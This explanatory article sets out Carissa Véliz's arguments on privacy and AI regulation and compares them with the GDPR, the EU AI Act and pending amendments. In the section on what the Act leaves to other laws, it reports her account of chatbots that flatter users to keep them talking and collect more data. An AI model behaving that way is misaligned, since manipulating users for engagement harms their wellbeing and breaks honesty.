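# Carissa Véliz on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and data protection

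## Who Carissa Véliz is and which European laws she comments on

Carissa Véliz is a philosopher who writes about privacy and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She is an associate professor at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and a fellow of Hertford College. She was born in Mexico, studied in Salamanca and New York, and took her doctorate at Oxford with a thesis called *On Privacy*. In much of her public work, she argues for new laws to restrict what companies and states may do with personal data, and so to restrain the AI systems that rely on it. The European Union already has two laws in this area, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act.

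### Career and public roles

Véliz became interested in privacy while researching her own family, she told Hendrix (2021) in *Carissa Véliz*, an interview for the website Tech Policy Press. She was writing a dissertation on another topic when she began to look into the lives of her relatives, refugees from the Spanish Civil War who had settled in Mexico. The archives held things they had never told her, and she wondered whether she had a right to know them or to publish them. That same summer, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for US intelligence, revealed mass surveillance by governments. Véliz looked for what philosophers had written about privacy, found little, most of it out of date, and changed her dissertation topic to privacy.

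Her first book, *Privacy Is Power* (2020), is for general readers, and *The Economist* chose it as a book of the year. She published an academic book, *The Ethics of Privacy and Surveillance*, in 2024. Her latest, *Prophecy*, came out in the United States on 21 April 2026 and in Britain on 7 May. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's announcement, *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*, she argues in the book that forecasts about people are tools of power more than neutral descriptions.

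Official documents confirm two of her roles in public policy. On 23 February 2021 she gave evidence to the British Parliament, transcribed in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Freedom of expression online* (2021). She also belonged to the group of experts who prepared Spain's charter of digital rights, and the Gobierno de España's *Carta Derechos Digitales* (2021) lists her in its acknowledgements. The charter has no legal force. It is also poor evidence of Véliz's own views because, according to a footnote, the experts did not agree on every point. Her University of Oxford profile, *Professor Carissa Véliz*, lists the US Congress and the European Commission among the bodies she advises, but gives no occasion or document for either. It also mentions consulting work for companies, from startups to members of the Fortune 500.

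She also has a tie to Proton AG, which provides encrypted email and a virtual private network, a service that hides a user's internet traffic from outsiders. The Proton Foundation's *Building an Internet where people come before profits* lists her as a trustee, along with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and Andy Yen, one of Proton's founders. heise online's *Proton* reports that the founders gave the foundation, a Swiss non-profit, enough shares to make it the company's majority shareholder (the foundation's own term is "primary shareholder"). Véliz recommended Proton's email service to Hendrix in 2021 and again in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Harvesting* (Véliz and Law, 2023), both before Proton announced the foundation in June 2024. Stricter rules on personal data would probably still be good for Proton's business, so the connection is relevant to her proposals,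 though it doesn't determine whether her arguments are sound.

### Privacy as a form of power

Véliz starts from the claim that whoever holds personal data gains power over the people it describes. The holder can predict their behaviour and try to change it, so privacy is political as well as personal. In *What Does Privacy Really Mean Under Surveillance Capitalism?*, an essay published with her first book, she concludes that the wealthy will rule if companies get the data, and that some form of authoritarianism will follow if governments get too much of it.

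In the 2021 interview with Hendrix, she explained why she speaks of power when others speak of money. She borrows Bertrand Russell's idea that power, like energy, changes from one form into another. A company can turn economic power into political power by spending its profits from data on lobbying. She also draws on Michel Foucault's point that the powerful decide what counts as knowledge about everyone else. Her example is Google, which sorts people by age, gender and interests. Advertisers then treat people according to those labels, whether or not they would accept the labels themselves.

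The political side of the claim rests on the further observation that data about one person usually describe others too. Véliz made this point in an article for *New Statesman America* after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm. By her figures, 270,000 Facebook users agreed to let the firm collect their data, and through them it reached 87 million of their friends, more than 300 for each person who consented. A DNA test also reveals something about the person's parents, children and distant cousins. The figures are good evidence that consent by a few can expose many, but much weaker evidence that the firm gained power over votes. For that, Véliz relies on the whistleblower Christopher Wylie's belief that the firm's interference decided the Brexit referendum, which she qualifies with "if he is right".

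### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR is the EU's general law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive, which required each member state to pass its own law. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the resulting national laws differed widely, so the EU chose a regulation, which binds companies and citizens directly. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

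For example, a free torch app only switches on a phone's light, yet it requests access to the phone's location when the user first opens it.

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The app's developer may never learn the user's name, and the records might hold only a number for the phone and a list of places and times. They are still personal data if somebody could reasonably work out whose phone it is, and a few weeks of locations will usually show where the owner sleeps and works. Truly anonymous information falls outside the law, but Véliz conceded to Hendrix in 2021 that the line between the two is very hard to draw, because data that looked harmless become personal once somebody builds a tool that can link them to people.

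The GDPR requires the developer to have one of six legal grounds before doing anything with the location data. Four of them apply when using the data is necessary to perform a contract, meet a legal obligation, protect someone's life or carry out a task in the public interest. The other two, consent and legitimate interest, matter most for the data economy, the business of collecting, trading and profiting from personal data.

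Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The user of the torch app must actively agree, for example by tapping a button, and a box that the developer ticked in advance does not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Véliz doubts that people's consent can be informed. In the 2023 interview, Véliz and Law, she argues that nobody who taps "agree" can know what others will infer from the data or where the data will end up. She also told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in 2021 that her location data contain data about her neighbours. This is a second difficulty for the torch app, because its user's neighbours have not agreed to anything.

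Legitimate interest allows a company to use personal data without consent if it has a lawful aim, if it needs the data to reach that aim, and if the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. Suppose the developer keeps a short log of technical faults in order to repair the app. Users would expect that, it costs them little, and the ground probably holds. Selling their movements to a data broker, a company that gathers personal data and sells them or profiles built from them, is a much harder case to make, because hardly anyone expects a torch to report where they have been. The choice of ground also decides who has to act first. Under consent nothing may happen until the user agrees, whereas under legitimate interest the company may begin and the user has to object. (A separate EU law on electronic communications requires consent for reading most kinds of information off a phone,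 so the torch app could not avoid the question altogether.)

Besides requiring a legal ground, the GDPR limits how much personal data a company may collect and what it may do with the data later. Data minimisation means that the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the stated purpose. An app that only provides light does not need the user's location and should not ask for it. If the developer adds a display of the local sunset time, the app needs to know the user's town but not the street. The principle is weakened by the fact that the company states the purpose itself, so a developer who includes targeted advertising can argue for collecting much more data.

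Purpose limitation means that data collected for one purpose may not be reused for an incompatible one. The developer who collected a user's location to show the sunset may not offer the same records to an insurer a year later. The Spanish government repeated both principles in the charter that Véliz helped to prepare, along with limits on how long anyone may keep the data and people's right to be told, when their data are collected, what they are for. People may also ask for a copy of their data, correct them and in many cases have them erased.

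Each member state has an independent data protection authority that enforces these rules. The authority can order the developer to stop and, for the most serious breaches, fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A user of the torch app can complain to the authority for free. If the answer is unsatisfactory, she can sue the authority in a national court. That court may refer a question of interpretation to the European Court of Justice, but Kaminski and Selbst note that she cannot take the case there herself. She can also sue the developer in a national court and claim compensation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including to its definition of personal data.

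### How the AI Act differs

The AI Act is newer and comes from a different branch of law. The European Parliament adopted it on 13 March 2024 (Lin, 2024, *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). It entered into force that August and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. In July 2026, an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

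Kaminski and Selbst trace the AI Act's design to European product safety rules, which require a manufacturer to show that a lift or a toy is safe before selling it. The Act treats AI systems in much the same way. It focuses on the risk that a system's use creates and sorts uses into four tiers, whereas the GDPR focuses on people and the information about them.

| Tier | Example | What the Act requires |
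|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | Scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them worse for it in unrelated settings | Nobody may sell or use AI for this; some other bans have exceptions |
| High-risk system | Software that ranks job applicants or rates borrowers | Risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and further duties |
| Transparency only | A chatbot on a shop's website | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine |
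| Unregulated | A spam filter | Next to nothing, though the GDPR and other laws still apply |

The tier depends largely on what people use the software for. For example, a program that finds patterns in text is unregulated when a company uses it to sort mail, but high-risk when the company uses it to sort job applications. The provider, the firm that develops a high-risk system, has most of the duties, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, has a lighter set.

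General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme, because a model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer program has no single use to classify. Legislators added separate rules for them late in the drafting. Developers must document these models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

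The AI Act gives people harmed by an AI system less recourse than the GDPR gives people whose data a company has misused. They can report a breach of the Act to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, and can demand an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. But Kaminski and Selbst find no individual right of redress in the Act, even though concern for fundamental rights was a major reason for passing it. They acknowledge that courts may still let people rely directly on some of its provisions. They also point out that the Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which private European standards bodies write.

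The torch app contains no AI, so the AI Act does not apply to it. Suppose the developer sells its users' movements to a data broker, and a bank buys a profile built from them. The bank's credit-scoring system then marks down a customer who sleeps at several addresses, and the bank refuses her a loan. The GDPR applies to the collection of the data, its sale and the bank's use of the profile. The AI Act treats the scoring system as high-risk and requires its provider to test and document it. The fact that both laws apply does not settle whether a bank should be free to refuse someone a loan because of a forecast based on where she sleeps.

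Véliz has called for action at every point along this chain. In evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in 2021, she proposed ending the trade in personal data, testing algorithms in controlled trials before release, and giving people the right to know when an algorithm has helped decide something important about them and to contest the data behind it. These measures differ in cost and in what they would prevent, and a strict version of one might make another unnecessary. This leaves open whether the law should act on the data, on the AI system, or on the decisions people use the system to make.

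## Her case for regulating AI through personal data

Véliz has mostly wanted the law to regulate personal data. Her reasoning has changed little since her first book. She argues that companies profit from collecting personal data, that storing it endangers people, and that consent cannot protect them, so the law should end the data economy. Her argument applies to AI because current AI systems use so much of this data.

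### Why she would end the data economy

Véliz told Hendrix in 2021 that Google began with an excellent search engine but no way of paying for it. It then grew rich by aiming adverts at individuals. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, recommended that Congress regulate the new business. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government saw that it could copy the companies' data to look for terrorists. Véliz thinks this was well meant but mistaken, because terrorism is too rare for that kind of analysis. Technology companies later spread the idea that privacy was obsolete.

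She calls this a hypothesis. It explains online advertising better than it explains data brokers, because companies sold files on people's creditworthiness long before Google existed. Zack Glaser, who interviewed her in the Lawyerist Podcast's *Privacy, Power, and Prediction* (2026), pointed out that the credit bureau Equifax took its current name in the 1970s, after trouble over its data.

Véliz (2020), in *We need to stop the data economy*, called stored personal data a toxic asset because they expose people to identity theft and discrimination, and every record an institution keeps is a possible leak or lawsuit. Even data collected for a good reason can do harm, because somebody else may get hold of them later. When Véliz spoke to Hendrix, the Taliban had just taken Afghanistan, where the United States had apparently left behind biometric data on people who had helped it. A teacher there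 was trying to destroy her female students' records. Véliz observed that the teacher could burn paper records, but that digital ones sit on too many servers to be destroyed.

Similar risks exist inside the EU. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) recounts in *Europe's Cookie Law Is Really a Law About Surveillance* that journalists obtained billions of commercially traded location records from Germany and Belgium. The records showed movements around hospitals, trade union offices, military sites and NATO buildings. This is strong evidence that the trade continues under the GDPR, but it doesn't show how often anyone has used such records to hurt someone.

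Véliz doubts that people can give informed consent, because companies can infer so much from data that look harmless. She told the Lawyerist Podcast that companies try to guess people's sexual orientation from the music they like, and that the speed at which a phone's battery drains can identify its owner. She named no study for the battery claim. The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2026) supports her general point in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*. He argues that inferred facts go beyond anything a privacy notice disclosed, and that ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts so easily that the legal category of sensitive data becomes nearly impossible to define.

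Her other objection is that one person's consent puts others at risk, which better notices would not change. In Privacy Guides' *Interview with Carissa Véliz, Author of "Privacy is Power" and "Prophecy"* (2026), she compares privacy rules with speed limits and public health measures, which restrict individuals partly to protect the people they might harm. In *The data economy in 2021 and beyond* (2021), Véliz argues that some uses of data are so dangerous that the law should forbid them even with consent.

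She concludes from this that personal data belong with the things nobody may sell, such as votes, organs and the results of sports matches. The comparison with organs supports less than she wants, because the law bans selling a kidney but not giving one away. A ban on trading data would likewise leave companies free to collect and use data, so she needs further rules to restrain those companies.

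### The laws she proposes

The ban on trade in personal data is the measure she repeats most. In *Cherishing the World of Analog, and Advocating For Your Right to Privacy*, an April 2024 podcast from Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, she called it the most important step. It also appears in the notes to her episode of the Tech Humanist Show (2025) and as a chapter title in the Lawyerist Podcast of July 2026. The table also draws on an interview she gave to the business magazine Raconteur in spring 2025.

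| Measure | Source and date |
|---|---|
| Ban all trade in personal data | Véliz, October 2020; Véliz, January 2021; Véliz and Law, June 2023; Brave, April 2024 |
| Ban personalised advertising | Veliz, January 2021 |
| Ban facial recognition | Véliz, October 2020 |
| Require data holders to use data only in the person's interest (fiduciary duties) | Véliz, October 2020; Véliz, January 2021 |
| Impose duties of care on anyone who collects or manages data | Véliz, January 2021 |
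| Forbid collection unless the person opts in | Véliz, January 2021; Raconteur, spring 2025, as a better default |
| Make deletion work | Raconteur, spring 2025, as an existing right that AI companies fail to honour; Privacy Guides, April 2026, as a feature of ideal AI |

Hendrix lists more from *Privacy Is Power*, including stronger cybersecurity standards, a ban on surveillance equipment and more money for regulators.

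The fiduciary duty is the most demanding item. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers owe one because they know more than their clients and could profit by betraying them, and Véliz would extend it to everyone who holds personal data. Taken literally, it would forbid a great deal. For example, a bank that uses a customer's records to refuse her a loan is hardly acting in her interest, even if the refusal is sensible. Neither article explains how lenders could work under the rule.

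### What she says about the GDPR and ChatGPT

Véliz credits the GDPR with changing how people around the world talk about privacy and how companies collect and copy data and explain what they do with it. She told Brave that the law's drafters understood the problem well but faced too much pressure from industry. In 2021 she called the law a crucial step that had not stopped the abuse of data, mainly because it relies on consent. In 2025 she told Raconteur that lobbying was also to blame for the endless cookie banners. If companies collected nothing by default, she said, people would only have to say yes once.

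A general opt-in rule would most affect companies that rely on legitimate interest as their ground for collecting data. Without exceptions, the rule would abolish that ground. In February 2024, King and Meinhardt of Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also recommended moving from opt-out to opt-in.

Her criticism of generative AI has become sharper. In 2024 she told Brave that it was an open question whether ChatGPT complied with the GDPR. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did not seem able to tell people what data it held on them, give them a copy or correct mistakes. A year later she told Raconteur that such systems "do not respect privacy laws" in Britain or Europe. She argued that nobody can opt out of the training, and that a company will not erase one person's data because it would have to delete the model and train another.

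Much of her factual case holds up. According to Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?*, OpenAI admitted that it could not correct false statements about people or say where they came from, though the article argues that the privacy group noyb went too far by filing a legal complaint about this. In their 2021 study *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck, a computer scientist and a lawyer, likewise found no practical way to remove personal data from a trained model without considerable cost. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has nonetheless refused to let technical impossibility justify a breach of data protection law, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*.

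Véliz's claim that these systems break the law goes further than the regulators' position. In December 2024, the regulators issued guidelines for judging whether an AI company complies with the GDPR. The guidelines let a company rely on legitimate interest for training if it passes the usual test. Meyer (2024), in *Europe’s privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do*, thought the guidelines might be clear enough for Meta to introduce new AI services in Europe.

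### The landlord who hires a data company

In May 2025 Véliz gave an example of how losing privacy can harm people. Sanz, in *Muchos adolescentes ni siquiera alcanzan a imaginar cómo es vivir con privacidad*, quotes her as saying that landlords in England and the United States hire data companies to investigate prospective tenants. A landlord who rejects an applicant does not have to say why. Véliz added that the harm tends to appear long after the data were collected, when hardly anyone can connect the two.

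Véliz did not say which data the landlords buy. A landlord does need to know who the applicant is and whether they can pay, and in England must also check their immigration status. The table shows how data minimisation and a ban on the data trade would apply to information that a report on an applicant might contain.

| Information | Does the landlord need it? | Effect of data minimisation | Effect of a ban on trade |
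|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, income, immigration status | Yes | None | None, if the applicant supplies it |
| Unpaid rent at her last address | Probably | Keeps out old or trivial debts | Stops a paid report but not a free reference |
| Places she has visited | No | Removes it | Removes it |
| Illness or pregnancy, inferred from her shopping | No | Removes it | Removes it |
| Her public posts on social media | No | Removes them | None, if the landlord looks them up |

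Data minimisation does more here than the ban, and it is already law in England. If landlords there buy such reports anyway, better enforcement might help more than a new ban. Biega and Finck also count weak enforcement among the main obstacles to data minimisation. The ban's one clear advantage is that an authority can more easily check whether money changed hands than decide what a landlord needs to know. But it would also cover ordinary credit checks unless lawmakers made an exception.

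Even with both rules in force, the landlord could reject the applicant because of her accent at the viewing, without giving a reason. Turégano Mansilla (2021) raises this kind of objection to Véliz in *Privacidad en un mundo digital*, a long review of *Privacy Is Power*. She argues that the data economy is not the only thing that undermines equality, and that private life has always had its own relations of power, which privacy has often helped to hide. A landlord might also misjudge the applicant from her income and rent record alone. Protection against that would have to come from anti-discrimination law, a duty to give reasons or limits on the forecast.

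### Bias, scraping and harms without personal data

Véliz's own example in Véliz and Law suggests that collecting less data could make AI less fair. Amazon built a hiring program from ten years of records, during which it had mostly hired men, and the program marked down CVs that mentioned things like a women's soccer team. Finding such a fault requires knowing which applicants are women. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership argues on these grounds in *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) that employers may need to collect applicants' race and gender. The centre belongs to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, and member companies help fund it, so it has reason to favour a flexible reading of the principle. Biega and Finck, who work at research institutions, confirm that removing sensitive attributes can hinder checks for fairness. They add that cutting data may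 reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

But data minimisation limits data to what a purpose requires, and checking for bias is a purpose. An employer can keep a record of gender for the check and withhold it from the program that ranks applicants. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership concedes that a large dataset may be lawful and that a single item may be excessive. It cites a French case in which the regulator stopped a drug company from using the records of every active patient at the medical centres in a study, because most of them did not have the disease being studied. Biega and Finck also report that extra data bring diminishing returns in search, translation and recommendation, which means many systems could work with far less. Minimisation seriously conflicts with fairness only if lawmakers treat it as a command to collect as little data as possible.

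Scraping is a bigger difficulty for Véliz. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection* describes how developers trained language models on text they copied indiscriminately from the web. They bought nothing, so a ban on trading personal data, the measure Véliz calls most important, would not have stopped them. Nor would it stop Google or Meta from training models on what their own users have written. The ban might even help these two companies, because a smaller rival could no longer buy comparable data. Her other proposals would do more to regulate generative AI. An opt-in rule would cover scraping and the reuse of customers' data, and the fiduciary duty would apply to anyone who holds the results.

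Some harms from AI involve no personal data, such as those caused by a program that miscalculates the load on a bridge. Véliz accepts that data rules have limits. In 2023 she told readers of Véliz and Law that some worries about automated decisions have more to do with bias than with privacy, and she listed inequality and damage to natural resources among AI's other dangers. She told Privacy Guides that she objected to chatbots imitating people, and proposed that they should not use emojis or the word "I". That rule concerns design, and a chatbot could break it without using any personal data. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone made a more modest case for data rules on a University of Oxford podcast (2025), saying that regulating data is a good way to prevent some of the harms of AI.

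### The case for looser rules

Nicklas Lundblad defends the opposite view in an essay for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis. He recently led public policy work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer that would gain from looser rules. He argues that the first privacy laws responded to state databases in the 1970s and treated collection itself as a danger. In his view, AI has changed the balance of risk and benefit because it can find knowledge that nobody expected the data to contain. Genetic records might lead to new treatments, but a researcher cannot state a purpose that she has yet to discover. Lundblad would therefore let people collect data for exploration and have the law punish manipulation and other harmful uses.

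Véliz has an answer to the last part, though she was not replying to him. If harm appears years after collection and nobody can trace it back, a law that applies only after clear harm will usually come too late. Stored data also attract attackers, whatever the collector intended. In 2021 she rejected the related argument that the West must loosen its rules to keep up with China, which she called a "race to the moral bottom". She also expected advanced AI to need less data, since people learn without hundreds of thousands of examples. That has not yet happened with the models most relevant here, which the Centre for Information Policy Leadership still described in December 2025 as needing particularly large and diverse datasets.

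Her answer is weaker on medical research, where the benefits may be large and delay also causes deaths. But Lundblad overstates the obstacle. The GDPR already treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was first collected, if researchers apply safeguards. A ban on trade in personal data would not stop a hospital from studying its own records. The arguments for discovery are much stronger for a cancer registry than for an advertising profile, and Lundblad does not explain in the essay how a regulator would distinguish exploration from stockpiling data.

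### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR. Under its amendments, information would not count as personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if another company could. A data broker that held only phone identifiers and locations might then claim that the GDPR did not apply to it.

The member states rejected that change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced as a simplification. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they would keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes.

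They largely followed the Commission on AI. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many developers already rely on that basis, but its use for training is disputed. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted it in summary proceedings, when the court refused a consumer association's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. Other courts need not follow that ruling.

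noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the new article a "digital expropriation". The group reads it as a presumption that an AI company's interests outweigh people's rights, even for data that are decades old. The member states added a reference to the right to object, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the agreement, told a different story in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), saying that it maintained high standards of privacy. Much depends on whether a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned in each case. If so, the article mostly confirms what developers already do. If not, it removes the main limit on legitimate interest.

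None of this is law as of December 2026. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the Parliament, the member states and the Commission must then agree on a text.

Véliz does not appear to have commented publicly on the amendments. But about half a year before the Commission proposed them, she told Raconteur she feared that lawmakers would adapt the law to the technology when they should be making companies obey it. If she is right that the training is currently unlawful, Article 88bis would do what she feared by legalising it. If the Cologne court is right, the article would make explicit a permission that companies already have.

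## How the EU AI Act compares with her demands

Véliz seems to have said far less about the AI Act than about the GDPR, so this comparison rests on her general demands and is not her own verdict on the law. Two months after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, she called in *Harvard Business Review* for oversight of algorithms but did not mention the proposal. She also did not mention the finished law in *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), an Oxford podcast about her book of that name. She complained there that anyone may make a prediction about another person and act on it with "no liability, no limits, no regulation". This is an exaggeration for the EU, since the Act has rules on predicting crime and on software for hiring and credit.

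### Why she wants binding law

In January 2021, Véliz argued that it was digital technology's turn to be regulated, as earlier generations had regulated the big industries of their time, including railways, drugs, food, cars and aeroplanes. She also called for countries to agree on minimum standards for privacy, cybersecurity and AI, and hoped that enough of them together could press China to cooperate. The AI Act achieves a little of this, since it binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and Kaminski and Selbst think it could greatly influence lawmaking elsewhere. But other countries do not agree to minimum standards by trading with Europe.

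Véliz told Sanz in 2025 that people need the law's help because they feel the danger when they jump out of an aeroplane but feel nothing when a company sells their data to an irresponsible broker. The comparison with drugs and food is strongest here, because buyers cannot see contamination either. It is weaker because a medicine has a fixed composition and an approved use, whereas developers keep changing their software and customers keep finding new uses for it.

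She returns to the example of medicine in the postscript to *Prophecy*, quoted on the University of Texas website Ethics Unwrapped. She writes that working on the ethics of AI does not mean giving up on regulation, because "good laws are based on ethics", and that anyone who knows medical ethics recognises that medicine needs both ethics and regulation.

### Testing before release

In the *Harvard Business Review* article *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines*, Véliz (2021) called for randomised controlled trials of algorithms that make predictions about people. She also suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. At the time, she wrote, people learned of faults only after the damage was done, as when an algorithm in Michigan falsely accused 34,000 unemployed people of fraud.

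Her example is a trial of software that assesses job applicants. The employer divides the applicants into two groups. The software scores everyone, but its scores decide who gets hired only in the first group, while people assess the second. If applicants in the second group get jobs despite low scores and do well, the software is probably faulty.

The second group provides evidence that employers normally lack, because an employer who rejects everyone with a low score never finds out how they would have worked. But the evidence is incomplete. If the software gives low scores to 100 people in the second group, and recruiters hire 20 of them and 15 do well, the employer learns that it would have missed 15 good workers by relying on the software. It still doesn't know how the other 80 would have done, and the recruiters presumably chose the 20 because they looked promising. Judging how well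 people do in a job also takes a year or more, and by then the developer may have replaced the software.

The AI Act requires less rigorous testing than Véliz demands. The provider of a high-risk system must test it before release against measures chosen in advance, document the results and keep monitoring the system after selling it, but the Act does not require a randomised trial. For most high-risk systems, including hiring software, the provider also certifies its own compliance. Drug companies run their own trials, but they must convince a regulator before they may sell the drug. Because European lawmakers took product safety as their model and Véliz took medicines, the largest gap between the Act and her demands is independent approval.

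### Surveillance

Véliz told Sanz that losing privacy can take away people's freedom to meet and protest peacefully, because those who fear what they have said begin to censor themselves. The AI Act bans several kinds of surveillance that might have this effect. Cotino Hueso (2025), in *¿Cuándo “no es no”?*, lists social scoring, the mass scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work and school among the practices the Act prohibits. The table compares Véliz's proposals with these bans, the ban on live facial recognition and the Act's exclusion of national security.

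| Subject | What the Act bans | What it still allows | Véliz's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public places | Use by the police | Police searches for certain victims, suspects and threats; uses outside policing | Ban facial recognition (October 2020) |
| Scraping of faces | AI that builds or expands facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Targeted collection; scraping for other purposes, such as training image generators | Collect data only from people who opt in (January 2021) |
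| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education | Medical and safety uses; use on customers | None known |
| Social scoring | Scores for behaviour or personality that lead to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | Scores that use relevant data for a legitimate purpose | None known, though a ban on trading data would remove much of the material |
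| National security | Nothing | Any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | None known on the exclusion itself |

The police may use live facial recognition to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes, such as murder and rape, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police may begin first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The police may use it for these purposes only if their country has passed a law permitting it.

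These conditions limit whom the police may look for, but the cameras must still scan everyone who walks past. Someone on the way to a demonstration cannot tell whether the police are looking for a kidnapper or for her, so she might stay at home even if they obey every rule. The police may also run facial recognition on recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk but does not ban. It matters little to a protester whether the police identify her on the day or a week later. The complete ban that Véliz proposed would deal with both problems, but it would also stop the police from using the technology to find an abducted child, which is the hardest case for her position.

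The Act's ban on emotion recognition protects workers and pupils because they can hardly refuse it. A call centre may not use software that detects anger in its employees' voices, but it may use the same software on customers if it tells them and complies with the GDPR. Véliz's argument about self-censorship applies to both employees and customers.

The ban on social scoring comes closest to addressing the harm in her landlord example. Suppose a landlord in Madrid uses an AI system to score applicants on several years of shopping and nights out, and rejects one for her low score. The ban may well apply, because he would be treating her badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. It would not apply if he bought the same records and read them himself, because no AI system would have produced a score. A ban on trading personal data would cover both cases.

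The Act's national security exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as intelligence agencies. If the police later use the same system to investigate burglaries, the Act applies to that use. When Véliz and Green discussed philosophers who would accept total surveillance to prevent human extinction, Véliz objected that such surveillance would create a totalitarian state. Her objection is a good reason to distrust security as a blanket justification, but it does not show how the Act should change. The EU also has little room to change the exclusion, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still limit what intelligence agencies may do.

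### What the Act leaves to other laws

The AI Act does not ban the trade in personal data, Véliz's main target. Providers of high-risk systems must keep track of where their training data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. That might expose an unlawful purchase, but whether a purchase is unlawful depends on the GDPR. The GDPR also governs shops' use of facial recognition on their customers.

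The Act leaves personalised advertising, which she would also ban, largely untouched. It prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but according to its explanatory preamble, common and lawful advertising practices do not in themselves count as manipulation. Separate rules for online platforms forbid adverts that target children through profiling or anyone on the basis of sensitive data.

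Chatbots raise a similar difficulty. The Act's transparency rule protects people who might mistake a chatbot for a human, but Véliz worries about people who know it is a machine. In Véliz and Green, she described chatbots that flatter their users to keep them talking and collect more data, until some users lose touch with their friends and with reality. A notice would not help them much. The Act's ban on manipulation might help, but only if the authorities could show that the flattery distorted a user's behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

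### Critics and defenders of the Act

The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who like Véliz works at Oxford, supports regulating AI but thinks the EU's rules are too weak. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, she blames lobbying by technology companies and member states. She criticises the reliance on companies to certify themselves, the weak oversight and the broad exceptions for governments and businesses. Smuha and Yeung similarly argue in *The European Union’s AI Act* that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress.

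Véliz would probably agree with most of this. She blamed lobbying for the weaknesses of the GDPR, and her proposed agency would take the final decision away from the developer. She also told Green that Elon Musk is probably richer than all the agencies trying to regulate him put together, which is a reason to doubt that they can check companies' assessments. Both scholars are suspicious of what the industry says about the future. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI's existential crisis* that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of their own technology's dangers. Véliz regards such promises as sales pitches. But Wachter focuses on closing gaps in the rules for AI and in the liability rules that let injured people claim compensation, while Véliz would start with the supply of data.

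Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who advised on the Act from its earliest stages, calls it "a rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025) and defends the legitimacy of the process that produced it. She agrees with Véliz that AI needs binding law, but she trusts the lawmaking process more than Véliz does. In her earlier article *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, she observed that people who attribute great powers to AI have very different motives, and that some want to sell it or to escape regulation and tax. Her work on the Act gives her first-hand knowledge of it and also a stake in its reputation. Her defence does not refute Wachter, since lawmakers can follow a fair procedure, draft a coherent law and still leave too much to the companies.

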